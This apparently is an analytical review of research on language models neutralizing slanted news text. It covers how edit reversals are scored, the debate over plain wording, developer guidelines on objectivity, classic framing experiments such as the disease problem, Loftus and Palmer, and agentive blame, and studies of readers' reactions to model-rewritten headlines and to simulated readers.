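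The models correctly identified both the type and the direction of the slant in 18.9% of the articles they rewrote. Kimi was best at this, but it also found slant in 75% of the unaltered articles. Even when the models identified both correctly, they reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%), compared with 4.9% in the other cases.

The study attributes that difference to models recognizing the slant, but the strength of the alterations could also explain it. The correctly diagnosed articles contained an average of 3.5 recorded edits each, compared with 2.2 for the others, so they tended to be more heavily altered. The reversal rate rose by 3.8 to 4.7 points from the lowest alteration strength to the highest, about twice the apparent benefit of recognition. Recognizing the slant may therefore have helped very little.

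### When is an edit reversed?

Whether a reversal rate near 5% means almost total failure depends on how the study decides that an edit has been reversed. The study defines the rate as the number of edits reversed divided by the number made, and it doesn't require models to restore the original wording. It gives no rule for deciding whether a particular edit counts as reversed, and several are possible.

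Suppose an article said that the council "rejected" a plan, and the altered version says that it "torpedoed" the plan. This table applies three possible rules to four rewrites:

| Word in the rewrite | Original word is back | Planted word is gone | Added judgment is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rejected" | yes | yes | yes |
| "voted down" | no | yes | yes |
| "sabotaged" | no | yes | no |
| "torpedoed" | no | no | no |

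Only the third rule matters to a reader, but a person or a model judge has to assess the wording, which brings back the problems the test was meant to avoid. A program can apply the first two rules, but the first wrongly fails "voted down" and the second wrongly passes "sabotaged".

Strict scoring would be especially unfair for changes of order. Five paragraphs can be arranged in 120 orders, and a model that has never seen the original can't know which one the journalist chose. It could write a neutral article and still fail. The rates of 1.2% to 3.8% for order are therefore weak evidence that models can't write a neutral article.

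Strict scoring explains low scores less convincingly for single words. If each planted word had four equally good neutral replacements and only the original counted, a perfect neutralizer would still score about 25%. A score of 7% would require about 14 such replacements, and few words have that many. Some failures are also obvious. In one example from the study, DeepSeek correctly reported that the order of an article favored its subject, but left the order unchanged.

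GPT-4's 79% recall on Wikipedia sentences may not contradict these results, because that task was easier. An editor had already found a problem in every sentence, and GPT-4 was told this. In the inversion test, the models worked from their own diagnoses, most of which were wrong. Asking a chatbot for a neutral version of an article is closer to the inversion test, since nobody has marked the biased passages.

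The score for facts needs similar caution, because a program computes it by comparing words and numbers with the list of facts, and a correct paraphrase can lose points. The altered articles contain all the facts by design, so scoring them would show how much of the shortfall from 1 is real. Having human editors do the same two tasks would help even more, by showing what reversal rate a competent person can reach.

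### Does plain wording serve everyone?

These studies assume that a text with less evaluation is better, at least when someone has asked for it. That is open to dispute.

Plain wording is useful because readers disagree. An encyclopedia article on abortion has readers on both sides, and some of them will see the writer as an opponent if the first paragraph contains a loaded word. Plain wording gives them all the same facts and lets them draw their own conclusions. It is also easier to check, since a researcher can verify that soldiers shot 40 unarmed villagers but can't use an archive to settle whether the shooting was "barbaric".

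The objection is that some judgments are warranted, and that a flat text can hide the facts that warrant them. Consider three sentences about one event:

- "Guards beat a prisoner to death."
- "A prisoner died after an altercation with guards."
- "A prisoner died in custody."

None of them contains an obviously loaded term, but a reader of the third sentence has no reason to blame anyone.

Defenders of plain wording can answer that the second and third sentences aren't neutral, because they leave out who did what. That seems right, and it is why a neutralization should keep the source as its baseline for facts. But the neutralizer must then be able to tell a harsh fact from a harsh opinion, and GPT-4 mistook a reported insult for the writer's own. Model judges may even reward omitting who acted. All four that Zhou and Zhang tested rated passive headlines as less misleading than objective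 ones, so a system tuned on their ratings could learn to write "a prisoner died".

Words that describe and evaluate at once are harder to neutralize. An editor can replace "massacre" with "the killing of 40 unarmed villagers" and lose little except brevity. But if McDowell is right about words like "cruel", no neutral description covers the same acts. The editor can then attribute the judgment, as in "the court called the treatment cruel". Attribution works well when the judgment is disputed, but when nobody seriously disputes it, attribution makes an established finding look like one party's view. Wikipedia's rule against stating facts as opinions is meant to prevent this mistake.

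Quotations raise the same difficulty. The second and third prompts in *Neutralizing the Narrative* tell the model to remove inflammatory quotations, on the assumption that the tool's users are sensitive to biased language from any source. That is reasonable for readers who have chosen it. But a police chief's use of a slur is itself news, and paraphrasing the slur away protects the chief.

Neutralizing can also favor one side even when the model treats every sentence alike. Suppose one minister has told ten lies and another has told one, and a model changes "lied" to "made an inaccurate statement" each time. The first minister benefits ten times as often, and a swap test would not detect this.

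Plain wording therefore seems easiest to defend where informed people disagree about the judgment, and hardest where they agree and the loaded word is the shortest accurate description. A score based only on how much evaluation a rewrite removes can't distinguish these cases. Only experiments can show whether readers trust or even notice debiased headlines.

### What developers ask of their models

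OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules in the February 2025 version. One of them, "Assume an objective point of view", was a user-level rule, meaning a default that users could override. Another user-level rule had models present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Users could therefore get a one-sided essay if they asked for it.

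On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a major revision of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now follows five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision retires much of the detailed style guidance and adds a default about following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so a reversal on objectivity would be surprising.

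Two of the five values bear on rewriting, though neutrality is not itself one of them. Faithfulness to intent suggests that a model should keep a text's tone when paraphrasing and remove it when neutralizing, because that is what the user wants in each case. Honesty is a reason not to turn "guards beat a prisoner to death" into "a prisoner died in custody", even if the user asked for neutral wording.

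Anthropic's guidance on politics in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on fairness between sides. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see its model Claude as fair, and to be right about that. Claude should "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions" and generally keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals do with the public.

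Researchers could test this aim by using the swap design on editorials that a model has neutralized. They should code how much criticism survives and count how many facts about who did what remain, since a model could treat both sides equally by making both harder to hold responsible.

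## What framing experiments show about wording and readers

Coders can show that a rewrite changed "regime" to "government", but not whether the change makes readers think better of the people in charge. To test that, researchers give different versions of a text to different people and compare their judgments. Psychologists ran such experiments on human-written wording for decades before anyone used language models to rewrite text. The effects ranged from very large to none, and in most cases the two versions also differed in what a reader could infer.

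### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment tests equivalency framing. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group could accept 400 certain deaths, or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same options, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second. When the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 2014, the effect was about half as large but still clear.

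The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions differ in substance. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly* by making the wording precise, and the framing effect remained.

The framing effect depends partly on which outcomes a text mentions, not only on the words "saved" and "die." In 2010, Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner left out half of the gamble's description. The effect disappeared when one group read only about the chance of saving 600 people and the other only about the chance that 600 would die. It grew when one group read only about the chance that nobody would be saved and the other only about the chance that nobody would die. A summarizer that drops a clause could therefore change readers' choices without using loaded words.

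### "Smashed" and "hit"

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents. They asked each student how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, but varied the verb between students. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

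In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one accident and returned a week later. The film showed no broken glass, but 16 of the 50 students who had answered the "smashed" question said they had seen some, as did 7 of the 50 who had answered the "hit" question and 6 of the 50 who had not estimated the speed.

The students had little besides the verb to help them estimate speed. Four of the films in the first experiment showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one at 40. The verb was also informative, because "hit" and "smashed" may specify different speeds, as Loftus and Palmer note, and a student could reasonably assume that the researchers knew how bad the crash was.

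The finding has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, cite three earlier studies that found no effect of the verb, and found none overall in their own experiments with 1,204 people. In their last experiment, which compared "smashed" with "contacted", the average estimates differed by about 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as the d of 0.40 in Loftus and Palmer's second experiment is unlikely. However, all the participants watched the same nine-second video, and a different accident might give a different result.

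A larger replication in about 20 languages is under way. Zwaan reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus now recalls the students may have heard breaking glass. Since both groups saw the same film, the sound alone can't explain why their answers differed, but it may have made the suggestion in "smashed" easier to accept.

False statements affect memory more reliably than word choice does. *The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of a 1978 study by Loftus and colleagues, found that misinformation had a robust effect, though part of it came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A rewrite that adds a false detail is therefore more likely to mislead readers than one that only uses a stronger verb.

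### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since the mid-1980s, it has asked a random subset of respondents about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". In the early rounds, about a quarter or fewer of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little, compared with more than 60% of those asked about assistance to the poor. Later rounds show a similar gap.

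The connotations of "welfare" may not explain the whole 40-point gap, because "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not denote the same thing. To many Americans, "welfare" means cash payments to people who aren't working, while "assistance to the poor" can also include food banks, shelters and medical care. Someone who wants more food aid and smaller cash payments can consistently answer "too little" about assistance to the poor and "too much" about welfare. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris tested this possibility and reported in 2013 that Americans do think of different programs when they hear the two labels.

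The gap therefore reflects both what the two phrases refer to and the attitudes they evoke. A researcher could separate these effects by describing the same program to all respondents, such as a monthly payment of $400 to poor families with children. The survey could call it "welfare" for half of them and "assistance to the poor" for the rest, then ask everyone whether to raise it. Any remaining gap would come from the label.

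Coders face the same problem when a model replaces one of these terms with the other. If the source is about cash payments, changing "welfare" to "assistance to the poor" softens the tone but also makes it less clear which policy the sentence describes. Coders who scored this only as attenuation would miss a factual change.

### Who toppled the candle

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky tested grammar instead of vocabulary. They gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs. Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentive version, "she toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. In the non-agentive version, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. The two versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, but six of the verbs have different subjects.

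Readers of the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more, rating her blame at 4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.01 among the other readers. They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. In a second study, 179 students learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to her. Those who read the agentive version still thought she should pay more, $731 compared with $578.

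"The candle toppled" leaves slightly more room for another cause, such as a wobbly table. Fausey and Boroditsky raise this possibility, and for their third study they chose an event that people could watch, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The 589 participants read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore. Readers of the agentive version gave him 38.8% of the blame, and the others gave him 30.5%. The difference was about the same whether or not they also watched the video, so the two groups probably weren't just picturing different movements. But a six-second clip can't show what Timberlake intended, and "tore" with a person as its subject may suggest intent.

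The result is reasonably solid in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, 2022) repeated the first two studies with a large American sample and confirmed their findings. In Croatian, the effect on blame was smaller and there was no effect on the payment. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis, tested 13 accident stories on 462 Croatian speakers. The wording affected blame in four stories and punishment in none. Chance would usually produce no more than one or two significant results among 13, so the effect on blame is probably real but depends on the story.

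This is the most useful of the classic experiments for studying paraphrase, because models often make this kind of edit and an appraisal coder who looks only for evaluative words would record no change.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In experiments published in 2011 and 2013, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. The report began by calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city, then gave everyone the same figures. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely than readers of the "virus" version to favor enforcement, such as more police patrols, over social reform.

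*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes four follow-up experiments that found no such difference. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the report's other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word the report used. The first three experiments had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to detect one.

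In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reexamined one of the five policies that readers could choose, neighborhood watch programs, which both teams had counted as enforcement. Raters in 2011 had placed these programs at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but new raters in 2014 placed them at 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programs as reform, they found the metaphor effect in the data from Steen's fourth experiment too.

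The reanalysis would be weak evidence by itself, because recoding an answer after seeing the results can make almost any hypothesis appear supported. But the new ratings came from a separate group of people, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found the effect in a new experiment that offered only patrols and education reform as answers. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a successful German replication from 2016. The effect is probably real but small, and one ambiguous answer option can hide it.

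Both metaphors leave the stated facts unchanged, but each suggests a cause and a remedy, which readers may take as the writer's opinion about what would work. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to rate the alternatives and found that replacing a metaphor with "problem" also changed the meaning and vividness of the sentence, so "problem" isn't a neutral substitute for either word. Neutralizing a text has the same difficulty, because plain words also make an impression on readers.

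### What a reader can infer from a word

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, argue that people in such experiments respond sensibly to messages that convey different information. Even logically equivalent sentences can differ in this way. Holmes and colleagues describe a study in which people valued a basketball player more if he "made 60%" of his free throws than if he "missed 40%". The participants seem to have inferred that a speaker who mentions the successes considers the player better than average.

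Court records suggest that such inferences can be correct. Fausey and Boroditsky looked at trials for killing at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Cases with "killed" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 65% of the time, compared with 56% for cases with "died". The verb may have swayed juries, or witnesses may have said "killed" more often when the evidence was stronger. If the second explanation is right, a reader who sees "killed" has some reason to suspect guilt.

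The same reasoning applies to loaded terms. Suppose a reader knows nothing about a country and thinks there is a 30% chance that its government is repressive. Suppose also that journalists write "regime" for 80% of repressive governments and 10% of others, and "government" for the rest. After reading "regime", the reader should put the chance at (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%. After reading "government", the reader should put it at (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9%.

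Suppose a model changes every "regime" to "government". A reader who doesn't know this will still infer 9% from "government", although the journalist's "regime" justified 77%. The reader has reasoned well but reached the wrong answer, because the word no longer reflects what the journalist knew. An experiment that finds a reader effect can't show by itself whether readers are irrational, but that hardly matters for judging a paraphrase, because either way their conclusions have moved away from the ones the source supported.

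### How large the effects are

The table puts the five contrasts on one scale. The values marked "about" are conversions from published percentages or test statistics.

| Contrast | Early result (d) | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| lives saved or deaths | about 1.2 | 0.60 in Many Labs |
| "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" | about 1 | similar gaps in later surveys |
| agentive or non-agentive story | 0.53 for blame | about 0.35 in the Super Bowl study; confirmed in English |
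| "smashed" or "hit" | about 0.40 | no overall effect in 1,204 people |
| "beast" or "virus" | about 0.3 | depends on how researchers code one answer |

Famous experiments tend to have striking results, so averages over many studies are a better guide. For equivalency framing, Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of risky choices like the disease problem put the average effect at about 0.3. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of 0.50 when different people read each version. McDonald also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

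In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on several types of political framing, including emphasis framing. They found medium-sized effects (conventionally a d of around 0.5) on attitudes and emotions, and negligible effects on behavior. Much of the effect of emphasis framing may come from added facts, a question Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus examine in a working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions*.

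Published average effects of 0.3 to 0.5 probably overestimate the effect of a typical paraphrase. Replications in the social and behavioral sciences have found effects about half as large as the originals, on average. Researchers also choose wording contrasts they expect to affect readers. Fausey and Boroditsky changed six verbs in one short story, which gives readers much more to react to than a model swapping one word in a long article.

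### What weakens them

Opposing frames reduce the effect. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where people saw opposing frames. Someone who reads one summary of a dispute, rather than following it in several newspapers, is in the same position as participants in the simpler experiments, which had no opposing frames.

Wording also has less effect on readers who know the subject, and probably on those with settled opinions. The difference between "made 60%" and "missed 40%" had no effect on people who knew professional basketball well. In Holmes and colleagues' experiments, people who wrote longer descriptions of the accident before estimating its speed were less likely to show the expected effect of the verb. That analysis was exploratory, but the pattern appeared twice.

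*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 122 students who read about a medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice. Students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when it was the grammatical agent, but those with more experience did not. The two groups read different information, which weakens this evidence. The agentive version says the chatbot "made an error", while the other version never mentions an error.

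Framing effects also fade over time. Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported in 2010 that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave too much weight to the latest one because the effects of earlier ones had decayed. This is somewhat reassuring about a single slanted summary, but less so about an assistant that slants the news the same way every day.

A coded difference in wording is therefore evidence that the wording may affect readers, but coders can't tell from the text alone how large the effect is, because it depends on the word, the topic and the reader. An auditor who finds that a model removes the doer from 30% of sentences has measured an evaluative shift and can cite the Mrs. Smith experiments as a reason to expect readers to assign less blame, but would need an experiment on those texts to find out how much less.

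### Weighting codes by readers' reactions

If researchers can't test every text on readers, they could give more weight to the changes that readers react to most. Suppose one rewrite turns "regime" into "government", turns "reckless" into "risky" and removes the doer from a sentence, while another makes five minor swaps. A plain count gives them scores of 3 and 5. If experiments had shown that the first three changes move readers' ratings of the people described by 1, 6 and 4 points out of 100, and that each minor swap moves them by 1, the weighted scores would be 11 and 5, and the first rewrite would rank above the second instead of below it.

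To get such weights, researchers would:

1. List the changes that appear most often in the model's output.
2. Write pairs of short passages that differ only in one of these changes.
3. Show each reader one passage from each pair, chosen at random, and ask for a judgment of the person or event described.
4. Use the average difference between the two groups of readers as the weight.
5. Check on whole articles that the weighted score predicts readers' judgments better than a plain count.

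The last step matters because adding up weights assumes that each change has the same effect wherever it occurs, however many others surround it.

Ratings of how harsh each word sounds are much easier to collect, but they can be a poor guide to how the word affects people's judgments. Holmes and colleagues' participants thought that "smashed" implied a speed of 59 miles per hour and "contacted" 18, yet the choice of verb made no clear difference to their estimates for the crash they had watched. Those who saw the biggest difference in severity between the two verbs were, if anything, less likely to show the expected effect, possibly because they ignored a verb that didn't fit what they had seen. Ratings can also rank the verbs in a different order than speed estimates do. "Bumped" had the lowest rating of all, but it produced higher estimates than "hit" in Loftus and Palmer's first experiment,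 though only nine students saw each verb.

Measuring actual reactions takes many readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, a study needs about 393 readers per version, or 786 per pair. Testing 200 pairs would take 7,860 readers if each judged 20 pairs. Thibodeau and Boroditsky paid their raters $1 each in 2014. At that rate the readers would cost $7,860, but the total would probably be higher because 20 judgments take longer than their short survey and pay has risen since.

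Estimating separate weights for different groups of readers requires more participants. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between a wording change's effects on Democrats and Republicans, for example, takes about four times as many people, or some 3,100 per pair. The weights also go out of date, as the ratings of neighborhood watch programs did within three years, and they may not carry over to another language, as the Croatian results suggest.

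Most auditors probably can't produce a full set of weights. They could produce a few dozen for the most common changes, including dropped agents, and publish the unweighted counts beside the weighted ones so that others can apply new weights later.

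## Experiments on readers of model-written text

A language model's changes in wording may be weaker than the contrasts in the classic framing experiments, and they are often mixed with changes of fact. Several groups have recently measured people's reactions to text that a model wrote or rewrote. The results ranged from no detectable effect when a model replaced charged words with milder synonyms to a very large effect when a model's summaries made neutral or negative product reviews sound positive.

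### Milder words and deeper reframing

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Faisal Feroz and Jonas Kunst (2026) tested whether a model could make liberal headlines more acceptable to conservatives. They took 20 opinion headlines, each with a one-line description, from the American outlet MSNBC and kept the ten that a pilot group of 121 conservatives trusted least. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them, allowing it only to swap emotionally charged words for milder ones that expressed the same judgment. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate".

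In Study 1, 176 Republicans read the ten headlines, each in one of its two versions, chosen at random. They rated how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story and how open they were to its perspective. At the end, they rated how biased each headline was against conservatives.

For Study 2, Feroz and Kunst showed the same headlines to 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats. This time they let o3-mini restructure sentences and prompted it for wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style". In the new headline about the Civil Rights Act, people "viewed" Trump's action as permitting discrimination, and the description now mentioned an aim of simplifying hiring regulations.

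The table gives the difference in scale points between the rewritten and original versions, with 95% confidence intervals. Bias is rated from 0 to 6, and the other measures from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Study 1, Republicans | Study 2, Republicans | Study 2, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against the reader's side | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.04) | −0.34 (−0.48 to −0.20) | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) |
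| Tells the whole story | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.03* (−0.07 to 0.12) |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | 0.32* (0.22 to 0.42) | 0.10* (0.00 to 0.20) |

The figures with an asterisk come from a joint analysis that also included simulated readers. With both parties combined, the Study 2 rewrites changed the four ratings by −0.16, 0.27, 0.10 and 0.19 points.

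The Study 1 result is informative because its intervals are narrow. Trust ratings in the pilot had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so even the upper end of the trust interval, 0.17, is only a tenth of a standard deviation. But o3-mini had little freedom. In the civil rights example, it left the accusation of discrimination in place, and "permission" is hardly milder than "license". "Criticism" is also an odd word for an executive order, so the edit lost some accuracy. The experiment shows that substituting a few synonyms doesn't make a hostile headline noticeably more trustworthy to the people it offends. A model that removed every loaded term might have more effect.

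Feroz and Kunst also tested whether some kinds of reader responded differently. In Study 1, the rewrites made people with low cognitive flexibility slightly more open to the headline's perspective, but this was the only significant result among twelve such tests. If the twelve tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time.

In Study 2, trust among Republicans rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The rise was 0.32 points larger than in Study 1, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so the deeper rewrites almost certainly worked better. Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers see bias mainly in how a headline frames an issue and less in its individual words.

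The Study 2 prompt makes that hard to establish. It asked for a conservative style, although Feroz and Kunst write that the two prompts differ only in whether the model may alter the rhetorical framing. People may trust a text more because it sounds like their own side. The rewrites don't seem to have simply replaced a liberal slant with a conservative one, since Democrats also trusted them slightly more and saw no more bias against liberals. But these data don't show how much of the gain came from neutrality. To measure that, researchers would need a third version, from a prompt that allows the same restructuring but doesn't mention conservatives.

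The claims in the rewritten headlines are also weaker. A reader who doubts that Trump's order allows discrimination can still accept that some people think it does, so higher trust may be a sensible response to the change. A coder using the appraisal framework would record a change in engagement. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, the same edit would be an error if the original claim were an established fact.

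The rewrites may also have changed some facts. Conservative raters who compared the two versions thought the rewrite had added, removed or changed a factual claim in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the Study 1 rewrites. Feroz and Kunst report that the effects held when they controlled for how similar in meaning raters found each pair. But both versions of a headline have the same similarity score, and each reader was randomly assigned a version, so controlling for the score could hardly have changed the effects. A more useful check would be whether trust rose most for the headlines whose meaning changed most.

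Both studies used headlines that conservatives already distrusted, so trust had plenty of room to rise. A headline alone also gives readers nothing to check it against, and the effect might shrink or vanish if they went on to read an article that was still slanted. Trusting a headline is different from agreeing with it, and Feroz and Kunst did not measure whether readers' political opinions changed. They also warn that the same rewriting could make a false headline more credible.

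### One version or two

Another 100 conservatives saw both versions of each Study 1 headline side by side and rated the bias of each from 0 to 100. They gave the originals an average of 63.1 and the milder versions 59.4, a small but clear difference. People could therefore notice the edits when they compared the versions, but the readers who saw only one version showed no clear reaction.

Part of the explanation is statistical. A difference of 3.7 points out of 100 equals about 0.22 points on the 0-to-6 scale, at the edge of the Study 1 interval for bias. The two groups may therefore have perceived nearly the same difference in bias, and the side-by-side ratings may have measured it more precisely.

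An invented example shows how much precision a study gains when each person rates both versions of a headline. Suppose a rewrite lowers the headline's bias score by 4 points on average. People's scores for any one version vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points. But someone who finds one version biased will usually find the other biased too, so the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of only 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher needs about 50 people who see both versions, or about 880 people *per version* if each person sees one.

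Imprecision can't explain the result for trust, because the interval excludes all but very small effects. A more likely reason is that people who compare two headlines focus on the swapped words, since the topic and the accusation are the same in both. Someone who reads only the headline with "criticism" can't know that the journalist wrote "attack", and reacts to the headline as a whole, including its topic. In Study 1, readers who were one standard deviation more familiar with a topic trusted the headline 0.87 points more, about 17 times the estimated effect of the milder words.

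Raters who see two nearly identical headlines may also guess that the researchers expect a difference. They rated bias rather than trust, and a conservative can find one headline a little less biased than another without trusting either.

Comparisons can also understate an effect. Someone who reads both "A prisoner died in custody" and the version that says guards beat him knows about the beating, and may blame the guards when rating either version. Side-by-side ratings could therefore exaggerate the effect of milder synonyms and hide most of the effect of an omission.

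Audit coders who compare a source with its rewrite see both texts, as the side-by-side raters did, but most people who ask for a summary read only the summary.

### Simulated readers

Testing wording on people is slow and expensive, so researchers have started using models to simulate readers. Feroz and Kunst simulated each participant, or in Study 2 each one with complete data. They gave o3-mini the person's age, gender, race, politics, trust in the media, cognitive flexibility, political identification and familiarity with each topic, and prompted it to rate the same versions of the same headlines.

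In Study 1, the simulated readers reacted to edits that had no detectable effect on people. Their ratings changed by −0.44 for bias, 0.27 for trust, 0.25 for telling the whole story and 0.29 for openness. All four values lie outside the confidence intervals for people. In Study 2, the simulated Republicans' ratings changed by −0.96, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.55 on the same four measures. These changes were about 1.5 to 3.3 times as large as those of real Republicans.

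Because o3-mini had also written the new headlines, its predictions might have been biased in their favor. But when Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with o3, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, every model predicted effects on all four ratings in both studies. For perceived bias in Study 1, the six models' estimates ranged from −0.24 to −0.44. More capable models were not clearly more accurate, since GPT-5 overestimated the effects most on three of the four ratings in Study 2.

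Familiarity with a topic also affected o3-mini's simulated ratings much less than it affected people's trust (0.03 points per standard deviation, against 0.87). The format may have contributed to the simulated readers' oversensitivity. Each one received all ten headlines in a single prompt, which makes it easier to compare milder and harsher headlines than it is for a person who rates them one at a time.

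The models were also wrong about which readers would respond more. In Study 2, the rewrites had more effect on people who distrusted the media, raising their trust in the headlines by 0.36 points, compared with 0.17 for people who trusted the media more. Strength of political identification made no clear difference, although all six models predicted that strong identification would increase the effect on trust and openness. Liberals did not react badly to the rewritten headlines, contrary to the predictions of three of the models.

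An auditor who wants to weight coded changes by their effect on readers therefore can't get the weights from simulations like these. The simulations would give synonym swaps a substantial weight when the right one is close to zero. Simulated readers did correctly react more to the Study 2 rewrites than to the milder ones, so they might help researchers decide which changes to test on people first. All six models are from OpenAI and older than its current ones. Newer models might do better, but someone would have to show that with human readers.

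### Whole accounts of an event

Other researchers have compared whole texts, where a model affects both the wording and the choice of facts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first Ethnic Studies departments. Participants read either summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the default version as a historian and teacher. For the other two, it received survey opinions that gave its account a liberal or a conservative slant. Shu and colleagues report that the summaries were factually accurate.

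After each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

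The default text moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal text, but its effect was small (d = 0.14). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of GPT-4o's default version will be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. That description makes a tenth of a point sound larger than it is, and it depends on the averages falling on either side of 3.5, halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal".

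The default text had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. This is compatible with the overall result. If the four versions and the three political groups were equal in size, each comparison within a group would involve about 160 readers per version and have only a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. The data are insufficient to determine whether the effect is the same for everyone or concentrated in one group.

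Every participant read one of the four texts, so there was no comparison group that read nothing, and the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right. The two accounts can also differ in which events, causes and people they mention, not just in how they describe them. The result is good evidence that a model's ordinary account of history can influence opinions differently from an encyclopedia's, but it doesn't show that loaded words caused the difference.

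AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, includes the comment that such modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but framing effects also fade. Participants gave their opinions right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects would compound faster than they fade.

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Delaware tried to vary tone and balance separately. They used language models to rewrite real political news with neutral or extreme sentiment, and with balanced or one-sided framing. About 180 Americans each read one of the four versions, and another 45 read the original.

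The paper's abstract and introduction are hard to reconcile on the importance of tone. According to the abstract, extreme sentiment increased negative emotions and lowered trust, while framing had "more nuanced effects". According to the introduction, sentiment "produced minimal changes" and framing had more influence on how much bias readers perceived in the article. The study is also small, with about 90 readers for each tone. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d was at least 0.42, so it could easily miss effects the size of those in the larger experiments.

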